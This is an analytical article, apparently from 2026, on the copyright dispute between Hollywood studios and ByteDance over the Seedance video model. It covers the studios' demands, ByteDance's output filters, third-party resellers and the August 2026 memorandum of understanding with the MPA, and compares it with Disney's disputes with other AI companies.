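CapCut's filters protect the studios only if people use CapCut. By the time Seedance 2.0 reached American users, ByteDance was also selling access to the model through its business services BytePlus and Volcengine, and outside companies were reselling it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the price at one of them, Higgsfield.ai, as $0.30 per second of video, or $4.50 for a 15-second clip. According to the article, it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards extended to clips made through outside companies' services.

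Whether ByteDance's checks cover videos made through other companies' websites depends on where the checks run. If they run on the same servers as the model, every request passes through them. If they are part of the CapCut app, a company that connects directly to the model gets none of them and has to build its own. ByteDance could also run some checks centrally and leave others to these companies. Similarly, a clip made through another company's website carries an invisible watermark only if the model's servers or the reseller added it.

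ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 in its own apps before opening the general API. CapCut's *Seedance 2.5 API* (2026) still described access through BytePlus as "coming soon" on 6 August. The delay gave ByteDance some time to watch how the filters performed before outside companies could build on the model, although the businesses in the June test already had access.

### What the studios asked for and what they got

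ByteDance did the most to meet the demands about Seedance's output and the least to meet those about its training. The table compares the demands that reporters have published with what ByteDance has done in public. ByteDance may have gone further in its private replies to the studios.

| Demand | Made by | ByteDance's public response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop producing clips based on the studio's works | Paramount, Netflix | Checks on prompts, uploads and finished clips | Partly met |
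| Add safeguards against infringing output | MPA | Added in China by mid-March and in CapCut from late March | Met, though their accuracy is not public |
| Stop using the works for training | Paramount, MPA | None | Unanswered |
| Remove infringing material | Paramount, Netflix | Monitoring and takedown on its own platforms; no published account of what it removed | Partly met |
| Identify all infringements | Netflix | None | Unanswered |
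| Revoke third-party access | Netflix | Sold access to more companies | Not met |
| Confirm specific steps in writing by 27 February | MPA | No public list of measures until late March | Unanswered in public by the deadline |

Better filters cannot meet the demand to stop training, because ByteDance could block every clip of SpongeBob and still train its next model on his series. The MPA's letter also made this demand, according to a Variety report quoted by Social Media Today.

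Paramount demanded that ByteDance remove infringing material from its "platforms and systems." ByteDance has partly met that demand if it covers only clips that users have made, but has not answered it if "systems" includes training data.

The list of infringements that Netflix wanted could have become evidence in court, so ByteDance had good reason not to volunteer it. Netflix's demand about third parties had the worst outcome. In February ByteDance was only preparing to open Seedance 2.0 to outside developers, but by the spring anyone could buy clips from a reseller, priced by the second.

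## Why did the dispute lead to an agreement, and what did it settle?

ByteDance wanted to sell its models in the studios' home market, and it could offer better filters without conceding anything about training. The studios faced slow lawsuits that they might lose. Those circumstances probably explain why ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 17 August 2026, though neither side has explained its reasons in detail. The MOU covers safeguards on what the models produce. Nothing published about it settles whether ByteDance trained on the studios' films or prevents Disney or Paramount from suing.

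### What the two sides announced

An MOU is a written statement of what two parties agree to do, and it may or may not be legally binding. The text of this one does not appear to be public. The known details come from the MPA's announcement, which Piracy Monitor's report follows closely. The announcement describes "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on AI models that generate video and images, "like Seedance and Seedream". It lists TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others", as services that offer the models.

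Some reports made the agreement sound broader than this. Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) describes it as covering all of ByteDance's AI models, which would include those that write text. Knapp describes a framework for how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties", which sounds like a licence, but the announcement gives ByteDance no permission to use anything.

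According to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026), the MOU commits both parties to keep cooperating on protections for film and television content as the technology develops. This mild duty is the only one that can be stated with confidence. The word "maintain" and the MPA's comment that the MOU "formalizes meaningful progress in recent months" both suggest that ByteDance had done much of the visible work before it signed.

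MPA chairman Charles Rivkin praised months of "constructive engagement" and said the two sides would "further fortify those guardrails". John Rogovin, speaking for ByteDance, said the company "respects the intellectual property rights that underpin creative industries around the world", wording close to the first sentence of its February statement. Rogovin, who had received several of the February letters, admitted nothing in August, and Rivkin did not withdraw the accusation that ByteDance had trained its models on members' works.

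The announcement does not list the American joint venture as a party, although the venture, not ByteDance, moderates what Americans post on TikTok. The list of services includes no outside reseller such as Higgsfield.ai, so it is unclear whether the MOU covers the third-party access that Netflix wanted ByteDance to revoke. The list also omits Doubao and Jianying, two of the Chinese apps through which people first used Seedance 2.0, although the MPA spoke of protecting content "in markets worldwide".

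### Terms missing from the announcement

The announcement does not mention past training, payment, licences, a release from legal claims, audits, penalties or an end date. The full text may cover some of these, but a trade association would probably have announced any payment or admission about training it had won.

The pact's largest omission is training, since the MPA had reportedly demanded in February that ByteDance stop training on its members' works. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* concludes that the pact addresses the complaint about output "far more than" the one about training.

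A licence would normally list the characters, the permitted uses, the period and the price, whereas the safeguards stop users from generating the characters at all. The Next Web adds that the studios are "not obviously being paid" for whatever the models have already learned from their catalogues.

An audit clause could give the Motion Picture Association access to ByteDance's test results, or to logs of the prompts the service's filters had let through. Without one, the studios can still test the service from outside, as their lawyers did with MiniMax's Hailuo. Such tests can reveal a failed filter, but not which films ByteDance used for training. The association also continues to monitor for infringement, according to its *Fostering Responsible Innovation*.

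If the MOU sets no penalties, the MPA's main remedy for a breach is to complain publicly while its members consider suing. Suing over the MOU itself could be difficult because American courts generally ask whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms are definite enough to enforce. A promise to block a listed character within 24 hours of a request would be fairly easy to enforce, unlike a promise to continue working together.

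### Disney and Paramount can probably still sue

American law allows only the owner of a right under copyright to sue for infringement. The studios own the films, so the MPA had no claim of its own to give up over ByteDance's alleged copying of *Star Wars*. It could have released its members' claims only with their authorisation, and neither side has announced a release. MPA membership does not by itself mean that Disney or Paramount agreed to drop anything.

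A studio could also wait until early 2029 to sue over clips made in February 2026. A copyright owner generally has three years to sue, and each new infringement starts its own period.

The agreement might help ByteDance if one of the studios did sue. Its lawyers could quote Rivkin's phrase "meaningful guardrails" as evidence that the company did not intend people to infringe. Intent matters for contributory liability after *Cox* and for the size of any damages. The phrase would help less with the February clips, which people made before most of the guardrails existed.

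No studio seems to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by the time of the agreement. Engadget contrasted the agreement with the studios' continuing lawsuit against Midjourney, and The Next Web described the agreement as a choice to negotiate rather than litigate. YouTube creators, not a studio, filed the suit over AI training that MediaPost reported in October, though a studio could have sued later in the autumn.

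The main reports of the agreement quote neither Disney nor Paramount. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, mentions Disney only for the concerns it raised in February. The studios may have let their association speak for them, so the lack of quotes is not evidence that either was unhappy with the terms.

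### Pressure on ByteDance

The dispute had already delayed the worldwide launch of Seedance 2.0, and CapCut had left the United States out of the release of Seedance 2.5. Less than three weeks after Seedance 2.5 launched, the MPA said publicly that the new model had better protections, which would make an American release much less risky.

Governments had added to the pressure, although neither of the best-known interventions stopped the product. In February, Japan's AI minister, Kimi Onoda, had announced an inquiry into anime and manga clips. It threatened Seedance's output more than its training, because Japan's Copyright Act lets developers copy works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the owners. A generated clip that copies a recognisable character can still infringe. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but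 contains no fines.

The inquiry did not keep Seedance 2.0 out of Japan for long, as CapCut opened the model to users there less than seven weeks after Onoda's announcement. The Next Web mentioned the inquiry in August but reported no outcome. The inquiry may have mattered more as a warning that complaints would also come from outside Hollywood. Most Japanese publishers and animation studios are not MPA members, and nothing in the announcement of the agreement covers their characters.

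US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch published their letter demanding a shutdown on 17 March. They called the model "a direct threat to the American intellectual property system" (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). According to Senator Blackburn's office, they dismissed ByteDance's promise of stronger safeguards as "a delay tactic" and wrote that the company must shut the model down if it wanted lasting economic ties with "democratic, free market economies".

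The two senators had no power to make ByteDance shut down Seedance 2.0, and CapCut released it to paying users in the United States three weeks later. But ByteDance had good reason to care what Congress thought, because a 2024 law had already forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business. Blackburn, a Republican, and Welch, a Democrat, both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright bills. Welch had also introduced the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners demand records of the works a developer had used in training. ByteDance has published no such records, so a law like that could be more costly for it than a filter.

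### What the studios stood to gain

The agreement came just under six months after the MPA's letter. Lawsuits had been much slower. Sixteen months after Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the judge had still not ruled on fair use. The MiniMax case took eight months just to get past the defendants' attempts to have it dismissed. ByteDance replaced Seedance 2.0 with a new version in under six months, so a judgment about the original could easily have come when few people still used it.

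The studios might also have lost. *Cox* had made it harder to hold ByteDance responsible for what its users do, and American copyright law may not apply to training done in China. ByteDance's location was probably a smaller problem, although The Next Web explains the studios' choice by the company being "beyond easy reach of US courts". The judge in the MiniMax case had accepted jurisdiction over a Chinese company with far weaker American ties than ByteDance.

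Suing ByteDance would also have added little, at least for now, because the Midjourney and MiniMax cases already raise most of the same questions. Winning those cases would put the studios in a stronger position to approach ByteDance again. If they lose, they will still have the safeguards and will have avoided paying for a third unsuccessful lawsuit.

Their interest in licensing also gives the studios a reason to want filters. Few companies will pay for the right to generate Darth Vader if users can get him free from a competitor, so a studio that hopes to sell licences first needs unlicensed services to block its characters. Filters on Seedance therefore protect a possible market even though ByteDance has bought no licences. ByteDance might want to buy them one day. ChatAI's *Hollywood Pushback Prompts ByteDance to Strengthen AI Video Safeguards* suggested in February that the company was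 protecting "future partnerships", but this was speculation in an AI-assisted news summary, and neither side has announced licensing talks.

### Disney's other disputes with AI companies

Disney has dealt with at least six AI companies over its characters since mid-2025, in three different ways.

| Company | What Disney did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Sued with Universal, June 2025 | Still in court; no ruling on fair use by mid-October 2026 |
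| Character.AI | Sent a letter, September 2025 | The company changed how it used Disney's characters |
| MiniMax | Sued with Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, September 2025 | Still in court; the judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026 |
| Google | Sent a letter, December 2025 | Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated videos |
| OpenAI | Granted a licence and agreed to invest, December 2025 | The deal reportedly collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora |
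| ByteDance | Sent a letter, February 2026 | ByteDance added filters, then reached an agreement with the MPA |

Character.AI could comply easily. Its users had built chatbots that spoke as Disney characters, and the company could find those by name and delete them without changing the underlying model. It also had reason to act quickly, because Disney had complained that some of the chatbots held harmful conversations with children. Google's reported removal of videos was similarly easy, since it could take down clips that Disney had identified without deciding whether its models should be able to make them.

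The studios said in their complaint that Midjourney, by contrast, had ignored their letters and kept releasing new versions, while other AI companies had added protections.

OpenAI's case began much like ByteDance's. Users made clips of well-known characters in Sora 2, and on 6 October 2025 the MPA complained about inadequate guardrails. Two months later Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters from its own films, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* for use in Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal later collapsed, according to news reports, when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

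The Next Web writes that OpenAI withdrew Sora "amid legal and reputational heat". Cost may also have mattered, because generating video takes a great deal of computing power. Disney lost its most prominent customer for this kind of licence as a result. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes OpenAI as retreating just as ByteDance was adding Seedance 2.0 to CapCut. By the summer, ByteDance had one of the leading video generators but no Disney licence, which gave Disney more reason to care about Seedance's filters.

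### When is a letter enough?

These cases suggest that a letter works when the recipient can easily satisfy the studio and has other business that a public fight might damage. Google and ByteDance could both remove clips or add filters while continuing to sell their models, and both had far larger interests in the United States than one video tool. Midjourney's main business, by contrast, is generating pictures, so limits on what users could generate would affect the core of its product.

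Some simpler explanations fail. Size alone cannot account for the results, because Character.AI and Midjourney are both small American companies, and one changed its service while the other went to court. Nationality cannot account for them either, since ByteDance and MiniMax are both Chinese. MiniMax had used the studios' characters in its own advertising, though, and that would make any studio less inclined to stop at a letter. (Netflix accused ByteDance of something similar and, as far as is known, did not sue.)

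Six cases are too few to prove any of this. Three yes-or-no factors, such as whether compliance is cheap, whether the company has other American business and whether it used the characters in advertising, can combine in eight ways. Even if each of the six companies had a different combination, two would remain untested. The factors also tend to occur together, because a large company usually has both more to lose and more engineers to build filters.

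The cases also influenced one another. When ByteDance received Disney's letter, it could see that Disney was already suing another Chinese video company, and the same letter might have achieved less a year earlier. The outcomes are not final, since Disney could still sue Google or ByteDance. The public hears mostly about leaked letters, so the table would not include a company that quietly complied, or one that quietly ignored Disney without consequence.

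ByteDance is also an awkward example because the effect of Disney's letter can't be separated from that of later letters. Disney's letter alone produced, at most, part of a two-sentence public statement. The detailed safeguards came after four other studios and the MPA had also written. ByteDance might have added some filters without any letters, since it had restricted photographs of real people before Disney wrote.

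### "A truce, not a settlement"

The Next Web and eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) both called the agreement a "truce". The Next Web's main criticism is that undisclosed guardrails are impossible to assess from outside and "easy to loosen quietly". This is only partly right, because anyone with a subscription can test whether Seedance will generate Iron Man, and studio employees would presumably notice if it started doing so again. But outsiders don't know what ByteDance promised, so they cannot tell whether a given failure breaks the agreement.

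Blocking characters without also refusing harmless requests is harder than the same article suggests when it calls output filters "the easy part" of the problem. ByteDance will have to keep adjusting its filters, and the published terms set no standard for how strict they should be.

Critics have better grounds for worrying about how long the protection will last. The Next Web suggests that the pact may only buy quiet "until the next model drops". The announcement seems to cover later versions, because it refers to models "like" Seedance and Rogovin spoke of continued collaboration "as the technology evolves". But it mentions no test that a new model must pass before ByteDance releases it. The dispute began in February because the company launched first and built its copyright filters afterwards, and a rule requiring tests before launch would have addressed that.

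Performers have a separate reason to find the agreement weak. In February, ByteDance promised to protect people's "likeness" as well as intellectual property, but the August announcement doesn't mention faces or voices. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA is not a party to the agreement, and the published terms give Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt nothing they could enforce.

Senators Blackburn and Welch made their "delay tactic" remark in March, so they were not commenting on the MOU. ByteDance has since added filters, which address part of their criticism. It has not publicly responded to their demand that it remove unlicensed works from its data. The senators could fairly say that the delay worked, because Seedance stayed on sale throughout.

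The Next Web nevertheless calls the agreement "a notable win" for Hollywood and expects the MPA to present it as a template for rival video generators. Those rivals could also draw a lesson Hollywood would not welcome, because ByteDance released a model without copyright filters, attracted worldwide attention with clips of other companies' characters, and six months later had the MPA's public approval of its safeguards with no announced payment.
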